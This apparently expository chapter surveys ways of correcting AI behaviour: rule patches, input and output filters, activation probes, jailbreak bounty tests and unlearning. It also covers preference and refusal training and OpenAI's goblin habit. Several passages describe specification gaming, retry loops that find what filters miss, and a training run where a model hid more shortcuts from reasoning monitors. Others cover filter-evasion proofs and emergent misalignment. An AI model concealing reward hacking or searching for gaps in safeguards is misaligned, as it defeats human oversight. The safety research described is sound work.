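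Similar behaviour appeared before modern neural networks. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game and found that warships could serve as fuel tenders, waiting at the back to trade places with damaged ships. The organisers changed the rules to slow these exchanges. The new rules created further loopholes, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects many more cases and concludes that optimisation can exploit any freedom a task leaves open.

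### Learning from the pattern of patches

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed that a system could learn what a series of patches has in common. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. The robot then breaks a blue vase and later a red one, and the owner adds a ban for each colour. Armstrong suggested that the robot should infer from these patches not to break any vases. He hoped that a system given varied enough patches could eventually infer quite different restrictions, such as a ban on imprisoning small children.

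Even the first patch requires some learning, as Armstrong noted, because the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light. The next step should be fairly easy for a system that already has a useful concept of a vase, but going from vases to children is much harder. Arbital argues that a set of examples is unlikely to cover everything people care about. Armstrong also worried that a system might learn to manipulate the person who writes the patches.

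Patches also show only what is forbidden. The robot's three patches fit "break no vases", "touch nothing fragile" and "never clean the shop" equally well. To choose between these rules, the system needs examples of what it may do, much as a ripple-down rule needs a stored case that it must leave alone. Armstrong's proposal departs from Minsky's advice because it uses the exceptions to change how the system behaves in general, which makes most sense when the errors have a common cause.

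### Whether the argument applies to a best-match system

A nearest-neighbour program meets Arbital's first condition only in a weak sense. It searches for the closest stored case, but it has no goal that the blocked result served. It picks its second choice for resemblance to the query, so that choice may differ greatly from the blocked result. In the small matching program, B and A lay on opposite sides of the query *u*, so blocking B produced a very different answer. The program also doesn't look for the edge of the censor's circle, and it makes the same first choice if it receives the same query again.

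A language model blocked from writing "Paris" can write "paris" instead, without any attempt to evade the block. This is the mildest form of the nearest unblocked strategy. Unlike the happiness machine, a fixed model with a fixed block will not work through a series of ever better evasions unless something else searches for them. A user can do this by rewording a request until one version works. An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, can also try another route when a filter stops the first.

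Even a simple loop that asks for another draft after each block acts as a blind search for whatever the filter misses. Suppose each draft is bad with probability *q*, and the filter passes all good drafts and misses a bad one with probability *m*. If the program sends a fixed message after the first block, a bad reply reaches the user with probability *qm*. If it keeps trying until a draft passes, and the drafts are independent, the probability is

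$$\frac{qm}{1-q+qm}$$

If a request produces bad drafts 90% of the time and the filter misses 5% of them, retrying until a draft passes raises the chance of a bad reply from 4.5% to 31%. Limiting the number of attempts and then returning a fixed message would remove much of this extra risk.

### When a block becomes a training signal

A block that acts only while a model runs does not change its weights. If developers also use the block as a penalty in training, the weights shift towards whatever behaviour avoids the penalty and still earns the reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 points on average and a shortcut earns 1, and the developers deduct 0.8 whenever the model mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut and mentioning it now earns 0.2, less than honest work, but taking it without mentioning it still earns 1. Training can therefore favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it,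 even if the model never plans to deceive anyone.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

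Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The model wrote about shortcuts less, while signs of them in its solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model did not mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the penalty by what the model wrote would have greatly overestimated its success.

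In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed at roughly the same level. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss shortcuts less, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them. The quoted comparison covers only the wording, and shortcuts can become more common during training for other reasons. Google cites this episode to show why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning, where a person or another program might otherwise notice a shortcut.

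## Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter does not change the model's weights, unlike a penalty in training. Its value depends on how well it detects bad requests or replies. Methods range from word lists to small calculations on the model's activations.

### Word lists and classifiers

The simplest filter searches a text for items on a list of forbidden words, names or numbers. It takes almost no compute, and its owner can read the list to see what it blocks. However, like ChatGPT's name filter, it blocks harmless uses of a word along with harmful ones.

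A classifier instead estimates how likely a text is to be harmful, and the program blocks the text if the estimate passes a threshold. Developers can ask a general language model a yes-or-no question about each text, or train a model on labelled examples. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. A model had learned all the answers, and each filter had to withhold those about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of forbidden answers that the filter withheld, and the second is the share of other questions that still got a correct answer.

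| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the authors' names | 100% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
| GPT-4, asked about each reply | 95% / 99.8% | 97.5% / 99.6% | 92.2% / 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, asked about each reply | 82.5% / 75.3% | 99.5% / 9.9% | 92.5% / 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B with a trained final layer | 97% / 99% | 99% / 99% | 97% / 93% |

Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, withheld almost everything once the list grew to ten names. Training a single layer on top of Llama 2 largely solved the problem. The name search did well because nearly every question contained exactly one author's name, which Thaker and colleagues regard as a weakness of the test. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it had written the invented authors' biographies.

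A classifier can check the request or the reply. Checking the request saves the computation needed to generate a bad reply, but the classifier has to predict what the model will write. A question about how a poison works might lead to advice on first aid or to something dangerous. Checking the reply makes this prediction unnecessary, but a reply can mean little without the question. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, the reply may be just the letter "C", so Thaker and colleagues had to filter the questions instead.

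### Reading a reply as it is written

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so a filter that checked only the finished text would make users wait. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built for this situation. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates after the first four tokens are 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90, the program stops the reply at the fourth token.

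A filter cannot undo its decision to stop a reply, so its highest estimate of harm matters more than its last one, and a single false alarm is enough to end a harmless reply. To account for this in training, Sharma and colleagues first compared every estimate with the correct label for the whole reply, which made learning stable. They then gradually switched to comparing that label with the highest estimate so far, which decides whether a user sees the rest of the reply.

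### Probes on the model's activations

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model has already processed. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that each such check needs its own run of a second model, and that the second model has no access to what happens inside the first. A linear probe avoids both problems by using activations that the main model has computed anyway. At each token *t*, it calculates

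$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot a_t+b)$$

where $a_t$ is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, with 4 billion weights, takes about 8 billion.

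A plain probe of this kind makes many mistakes on single tokens, so Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens. If one alarming word scores 8 and the fifteen tokens around it score −2 each, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which gives a probability of 20%.

The second change dealt with the labels, which apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for that paragraph towards 50%, because half of its examples are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most of the training weight to the highest-scoring tokens. The probe could then rate the shared paragraph as harmless without a penalty, but training still penalised confident false alarms heavily.

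They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information from a model. Using activations from every layer, the probe missed successful attempts in about 1.4% of cases, nearly as few as a separate classifier based on the model Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than averaging the scores of two separate classifiers, because the probe's mistakes overlapped less with the classifier's.

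In Minsky's terms, a classifier that reads the reply is a late censor, while a probe can act as an early one.

### Cheap checks before costly ones

Most requests are plainly harmless, so a developer can screen everything with a cheap check and send only the doubtful cases to a better one. If the first check costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share *r* of requests, the average cost is

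$$c_1+r\,c_2$$

In one system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the system used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, about 77% of it for the first classifier. Replacing the first classifier with a probe removes nearly all of that 77%. In the final system, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to roughly 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

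The second check examines only the requests that the first one flags, so it can't catch harmful requests that the first one misses. If the first flags 98% of harmful requests and the second recognises 95% of those, the system stops only about 93%. Developers therefore set the first check to flag far more requests than are actually harmful. This is acceptable because a flagged request goes to the second check instead of being refused immediately.

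The second check's score can also be combined with the first's instead of overruling it. The final system decides by adding 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the total is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the reply would continue.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Training a classifier takes many examples of harmful and harmless text, and few developers have a large collection of real requests for help with weapons. Sharma and colleagues generated the examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Their rules on chemical weapons restrict topics such as acquiring and purifying controlled chemicals. They permit others, including common medications and school chemistry. The training data came from these rules in four steps:

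1. A model with no training to avoid harm wrote requests covering every category, and then harmful and harmless replies to them.
2. Another model removed any accidental refusals.
3. Programs translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied the examples, and a model wrote new attempts to get around safeguards, based on known ones.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless texts from contractors and fine-tuned one classifier for requests and another for replies.

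When a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new data. The rules also define the intended scope, which makes it easier to tell whether a given block is a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted topics essential for limiting mistaken refusals.

The filters were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A single leaked answer was thought less worrying because someone without training would need correct help with many steps to make a weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would produce detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

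None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful person obtained six across all attempts. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept displaying text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

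The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it too strict for real use. The test showed that a filter could resist people determined to get past it, but not that it could do so without blocking ordinary users.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a milder version of the classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with 5,681 automated jailbreak attempts of kinds absent from its training data. The model refused 14% by itself and over 95% with the classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be 50% smaller or larger. The increase was also higher for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

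The rate of wrong flags depended heavily on how much the rules covered. When they also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method wrongly flagged about 1.74% of traffic. Nobody repeated the large human test on either of these milder versions, and automated attempts to get past a filter cannot adapt to it the way a person can.

### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues set out to fix weaknesses that further testing had found in the old design. One classifier read only the request and the other only the reply, so neither could detect harm that depended on both. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the request. This increased the computation needed by half, and they then reduced it with the staged checks and the probe.

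For each version, people again tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it obtained more than five of the answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table also shows how much compute each version uses relative to the old design.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Real requests refused |
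|---|---|---|---|
| Old design (two classifiers) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the new filter adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with about 23.7% for the 2025 version. This is low enough for the filter to check every reply.

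Most of the drop in refusals has little to do with the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, and includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

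The evidence that the final system is stronger is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on it and found one serious weakness. At the old design's rate they would have found between three and four, so luck could explain much of the difference. No attack obtained all eight answers. The same was true of the staged version during its paid test. However, more skilled testers outside that programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. A count from one group of testers can therefore overstate how well a filter resists better-equipped people.

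### Blocked researchers and delayed models

A filter that refuses 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000, can refuse a much larger share of requests from the people most likely to trigger it. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, the filter would stop 5% of chemistry questions. The higher rates for chemistry in the first study and for harmless science in the tests of the probe suggest that mistaken blocks are concentrated in certain fields. RefusalBench found that even requests for quite ordinary research, such as enzyme design, can be refused, and some of those refusals may have come from filters.

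A company can respond to a weak filter by making it stricter or by holding back the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how developers test them.

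This is consistent with the good results from January. A filter that misses one harmful request in a hundred allows more damage when the model behind it gives better answers, so a miss rate that was acceptable for one model can be unacceptable for the next. Amodei's account also illustrates that a filter can cause delays for everyone, in addition to wrongly refusing requests and using extra computing.

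### Simple filters as a rival to unlearning

Filters are also an alternative to methods that change the model itself. Thaker and colleagues asked whether simple guardrails (filters and added instructions) could match fine-tuning methods designed to make a model forget something. They assumed that people could use the model only through its owner's service and would not try to defeat the safeguards.

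Instructions alone gave uneven results. Telling Llama 2 7B to answer as if it had never known the Harry Potter books halved its score for apparent familiarity with them, but twenty steps of fine-tuning did better. GPT-4, given the same instruction, scored better than every fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, although it is a stronger model. The instruction also reduced Llama 2 7B's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7% to 18.9%. On the invented authors, an instruction to forget did not change the replies.

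The filter did better on WMDP, a test made up of expert multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A small model first classified each question by whether it would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If it would not, the program prompted the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table compares this filter with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. A good correction lowers the first three scores and leaves the others unchanged.

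| Test | Original model | RMU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% | 31.2% | 47.5% |
| WMDP cyber | 44.0% | 28.2% | 37.4% |
| WMDP chemistry | 45.8% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Ordinary virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 48.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.1% | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| Conversation (out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 | 6.48 |

RMU suppressed far more of the dangerous biology than the filter did, but it also cut the model's score on ordinary virology by about half, to the level of guessing among four answers. The filter had much better locality but much more under-suppression. It succeeded partly because the test separates expert questions from college-level ones, which is almost exactly the distinction the filter checked for.

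Later work found that such a filter can have much worse side effects. A project in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) tried Thaker and colleagues' filtering on a somewhat stronger model. The conversation score fell from 7.99 to 1.93, while general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 56.0%. The filter may have classified the general-knowledge questions as exam questions but ordinary conversation as unsuitable for an exam. Thaker and colleagues had met this problem and added an earlier question about the topic to avoid it.

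The project's own system used four sessions of GPT-4, including one to filter replies and another to deflect forbidden questions. It lowered all three WMDP scores to between 24% and 28%, close to guessing, and kept the conversation score at 7.57. A filter can therefore match or beat a change to the weights on this test, but the best result required several runs of a large model for each request.

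Whether filters can substitute for unlearning depends on the purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough to keep harmful knowledge from users, whereas a legal duty to delete data may require removing it from the model. Yoon and colleagues class filters as suppression because the weights still contain everything the model learned. They add that many tests of unlearning reward any system that fails to give the expected answer. A filter that refuses everything scores perfectly on such a test, even though a model that had never seen the data would often give a partly correct reply.

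Thaker and colleagues expect filters to become slower and less accurate as the number of forbidden topics grows. Filters also work only while the owner controls access to the model, because they are not part of the weights that a company releases when it publishes the model.

### What a weaker filter cannot catch

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, there is a way to generate harmful requests that no efficient filter can distinguish from innocent ones. Their main theorem applies to filters that run much faster than the model, cannot see its weights or activations, and must accept nearly all innocent requests.

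The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, however many computers work on them at once. In one version, the solver must find the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by *n*, the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, someone without the primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, taking the remainder after each squaring.

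For example, let *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 77. Squaring 2 ten times, taking the remainder after division by 77 each time, gives 16. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can use a standard theorem to reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. Real puzzles use numbers hundreds of digits long and a much larger *t*. If a puzzle takes longer to solve than the filter's time limit allows but less time than the model's allows, only the model can recover the contents of the request.

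Other theorems in the paper don't require the filter to be faster than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the harmful requests. Ball and colleagues also show that for every model there is another whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. Here "harmful" means whatever a hypothetical perfect judge would call harmful, and the judge is chosen in the proof to suit the model.

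These results are about what can exist. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs are contrived, and some of those models cooperate with the attacker. But they argue that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have later led to real attacks. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, especially when the model comes from an untrusted source. The results don't show how often a filter will fail on a model that nobody built to defeat it.

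Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that safety cannot come from filters outside the model. They argue that a filter as capable as the model would make the model unnecessary, because people could use the filter instead. This doesn't always follow, because recognising a harmful reply can be much easier than writing a useful one, and a developer may reasonably want two capable systems that make different mistakes. The main theorem also doesn't rule out probes, because it covers only filters without access to the model's internals. A probe is far weaker than the model but can use the results of the model's computation.

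A later paper, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), argues that the gap in computing power between filters and models already explains many real failures, because filters have to decide quickly while models can reason at length. The failures that Cunningham and colleagues found in the old design had a simpler cause, since each classifier saw only half of the exchange. Letting one classifier see both halves appears to have helped, even though the model it guarded was still more capable than the classifier.

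Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* when a perfect filter for a rule can exist, meaning one that blocks every text that breaks the rule and passes every other. They assume unlimited computing time and a model that can produce any finite text. Under these assumptions, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a text breaks it. If such a program exists, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, if a perfect filter exists, a program can decide whether any given text breaks the rule by searching for a request that would produce the text and checking whether the filter blocks it.

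A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly. But a rule against computer programs that would ever do something harmful when run is undecidable, for the same reason that no program can determine whether every other program will eventually stop. Any filter for such a rule makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes may still be rare in practice, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for the average error rate. If replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists in principle, because a finite list could contain every forbidden reply, though the list would be too long to write out.

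They recommend that a rule about meaning or effects state what error rate is acceptable, for which uses and against what kind of attacker. They also point out that a rule can sometimes be enforced exactly at a later stage. For example, no filter can determine for every program an AI agent might write whether it would email someone outside the company. But a monitor that sees each action before it happens, and can stop it, only has to check the address when the program tries to send the message.

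## Training a model against particular outputs

Developers can also train a model to be less likely to produce a bad output. This correction adds no computation to each request and remains when a company publishes the model, but it can change other outputs that depend on the same weights.

### Unlikelihood training

Ordinary training raises the probability of the word that really comes next in a text. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a penalty that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted words. If *x* is the right next word and *C* is the list of unwanted words, training reduces

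$$L=-\log p(x)-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\bigl(1-p(c)\bigr)$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 1, an unwanted word with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the total, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The pressure therefore fades once the word is rare. A cruder method trains the model to make the logarithm of *p*(*c*) as low as possible. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that this goal has no lower limit and gives the model nothing to aim for instead.

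Even the gentler penalty affects words it does not target. Suppose a model listing languages gives a probability of 0.6 to "Spanish", which it has already used, 0.2 to the right word, "German", and 0.2 to another wrong word, "Dutch". Ordinary training pushes the score of "German" up by 0.8 units and the scores of "Spanish" and "Dutch" down by 0.6 and 0.2. With the penalty at α = 1, "German" goes up by 1.1 and "Spanish" goes down by 1.2, but "Dutch" now goes up by 0.1. At this α, penalizing a word whose probability is above 0.5 raises the score of every other word.

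Welleck and colleagues used the method to stop a language model from repeating itself. They let the model continue passages from Wikipedia, penalised words in repeated phrases, and alternated this with ordinary training. The second row of the table shows the effect of 1,500 such updates. The third row shows a model whose ordinary training had also penalised words from earlier in the text.

| Model | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity | Next word predicted correctly |
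|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.2% | 25.64 | 39.5% |
| Penalty on repeated phrases | 13.7% | 25.42 | 39.9% |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 26.72 | 39.5% |
| Human text | 0.6% | – | – |

This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce an unwanted behavior without damaging general ability. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only about 4% even with both penalties, and people preferred that model's text to the original's in 82% of comparisons. But repetition was a fault in the model's writing as a whole, so the result does not show that the same method can remove one harmful answer without changing similar answers.

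### Preference training on good and bad pairs

Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one better than the other. In direct preference optimisation, a widely used version, training reduces

$$\ell\bigl(\ln p(\text{good})-\ln p(\text{bad})\bigr)$$

where ℓ is a function that becomes smaller as the gap between the two terms grows. Since only the gap matters, the probability of the good reply can fall. If it drops from 0.60 to 0.10 while the bad reply drops from 0.30 to 0.01, the good reply goes from twice as likely as the bad one to ten times as likely. But the probability of all other replies has risen from 0.10 to 0.89.

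Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced this effect by training the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single question. During training, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

The reason is that preference training changes the last vector, from which the model computes every word's score. It moves this vector towards the difference between the good word's vector and the bad word's. Suppose these vectors have only two components:

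| Word | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | 0 | 70% | 64% |
| Never | (3, −1) | −2.5 | 25% | 2% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +2 | 5% | 34% |

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2), and the table shows the effect of moving the last vector by half that difference. The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels out, and the remaining direction favours "Yes".

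The same thing can happen with refusals. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the drop by removing training pairs whose two replies produced very similar activations in the model, which worked better than adding ordinary training on the good replies. Developers can therefore avoid the problem, but only if they check the model's behavior after training instead of relying on the loss.

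### Training to refuse

A simpler way to teach refusal is to fine-tune a model on harmful requests followed by refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* notes that the first token of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses, because the rest of the reply follows from it. A small change in the probability of one token can therefore turn a whole answer into a refusal.

The paper also gives a formula for how one training step on a request *x* changes the model's predictions for another request *x'*:

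$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y)$$

Here η is the step size, *G* is the correction derived from the training example, and *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log probabilities. Like the similarity function in Domingos's theorem, *K* measures how much the two requests depend on the same weights. Training on *x* leaves the answer to *x'* nearly unchanged only if *K* is close to zero.

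A toy model with one weight per word shows how training a model to refuse one request can affect others. Its refusal score is the sum of the weights of the words in a request, and one step of training to refuse "kill a person" adds 1 to the weights of "kill" and "person". That request's score rises by 2, and the score for the harmless "kill a process" rises by 1 because it shares the word "kill". The score for a request about baking doesn't change.

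If the developer also trains the model to answer "kill a process", this second step subtracts 1 from "kill" and "process". The two changes to "kill" cancel, so after both steps the harmful request scores 1 higher and the harmless one 1 lower. Training on contrasting requests can therefore narrow a correction, although Razin and colleagues found that pairs of similar replies can make training backfire.

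In a real network, overlap is much harder to avoid. Training on few examples may limit how far the weights move, but it does not reserve any weights for those examples, so in this sense even a little training changes the general mechanism.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that spread in this way. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the habit did not seem especially alarming at the time.

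ChatGPT's mentions of "goblin" became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that most came from one of the personalities users could choose. This personality, "Nerdy", used a prompt that asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the mentions, which made them about 78 times as frequent per reply with Nerdy as without it.

The cause was an unintended effect of a reward signal that scored replies during reinforcement learning on how well they fitted the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared replies to the same problems with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that the signal tended to favour replies containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

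OpenAI applied the reward only to replies generated with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies generated without that prompt. The company describes a feedback loop in which rewarded replies contained the words more often, some of the model's replies became examples for later fine-tuning, and those examples strengthened the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

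After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But GPT-5.5, which never included that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Later models still learned the habit even though OpenAI had removed the prompt that most often triggered it.

### Two remedies for the goblins

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. For its coding app, Codex, the company added an instruction to the text that the model receives before each request. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the instruction was never to mention goblins or other creatures unless this was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples containing the creature words.

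| | Instruction in Codex | Removal of the reward and examples |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The text the model receives | What later models learn |
| Where it applies | Codex | Any product that uses those models |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction | Train again |
| Main risk | The model may not follow it | It may remove some harmless examples too |

The instruction fits Minsky's advice better because it leaves the weights alone, targets only the unwanted result and allows an exception for relevant creatures. It was also quick to add, and OpenAI published a command that lets Codex users switch it off.

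Only the second remedy acted on the source. It conflicts with Minsky's principle less than it first seems to, because the goblins were no longer a particular bug. They appeared in several models and products and had an identifiable cause. The faulty reward was also a fairly specific addition to training, so OpenAI could remove it without redesigning the general method. OpenAI sensibly used the instruction as a stopgap while it corrected later training.

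OpenAI gives no figures for how well either remedy worked, but other research suggests that an instruction may not suppress a trained behavior. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. An instruction to refuse them reduced acceptance from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none. In another test, the model had learned to cheat on programming problems through reinforcement learning. It cheated in 53.6% of replies when told not to, compared with 41.8% when given no instruction.

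Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the goblin mentions by fine-tuning small models on replies that contained them. When the training used the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins 61.9 percentage points more often with that prompt than with others, so the behavior was mostly confined to that prompt. When the training used "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned them in 56.0% of replies with that prompt and 39.4% with others.

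The proposed explanation is that a model has a default character that influences all its replies, and that training changes this character more when the training prompt brings out something similar to it. Across 15 prompts and four habits, the further a prompt's typical activations were from the default ones, the more a habit trained with that prompt tended to stay confined to it (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

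This makes the spread of OpenAI's goblins somewhat surprising, because the Nerdy prompt is distinctive. The feedback loop may explain it, since it could carry Nerdy replies into training without their prompt. Earlier training may matter too. Zhao and colleagues found that after they taught a model one habit with no special prompt, later habits often spread more widely. However, their models were far smaller than OpenAI's and learned about goblins from examples instead of rewards.

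### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmful habits can spread too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its replies were disturbing in this way, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

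These models usually still declined openly harmful requests, so the effect differs from a loss of refusals. It also did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The code was the same in both cases, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the apparent intention behind it.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides evidence that such training strengthens a general character that the model can already express. It found a few directions in a model's activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised misalignment to as high as 45.4%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that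 rival explanations rest on different models and data, so nobody can yet say which is right.

These experiments show that the subject of the training examples is a poor predictor of which outputs will change. Because the training taught models to do harm instead of suppressing it, the results do not show that training against a bad output makes a model worse in other ways.

The effect is also less common than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became broadly misaligned both times. Those two models had more than 200 billion weights each, so the risk may be greater for the large models that companies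 offer.

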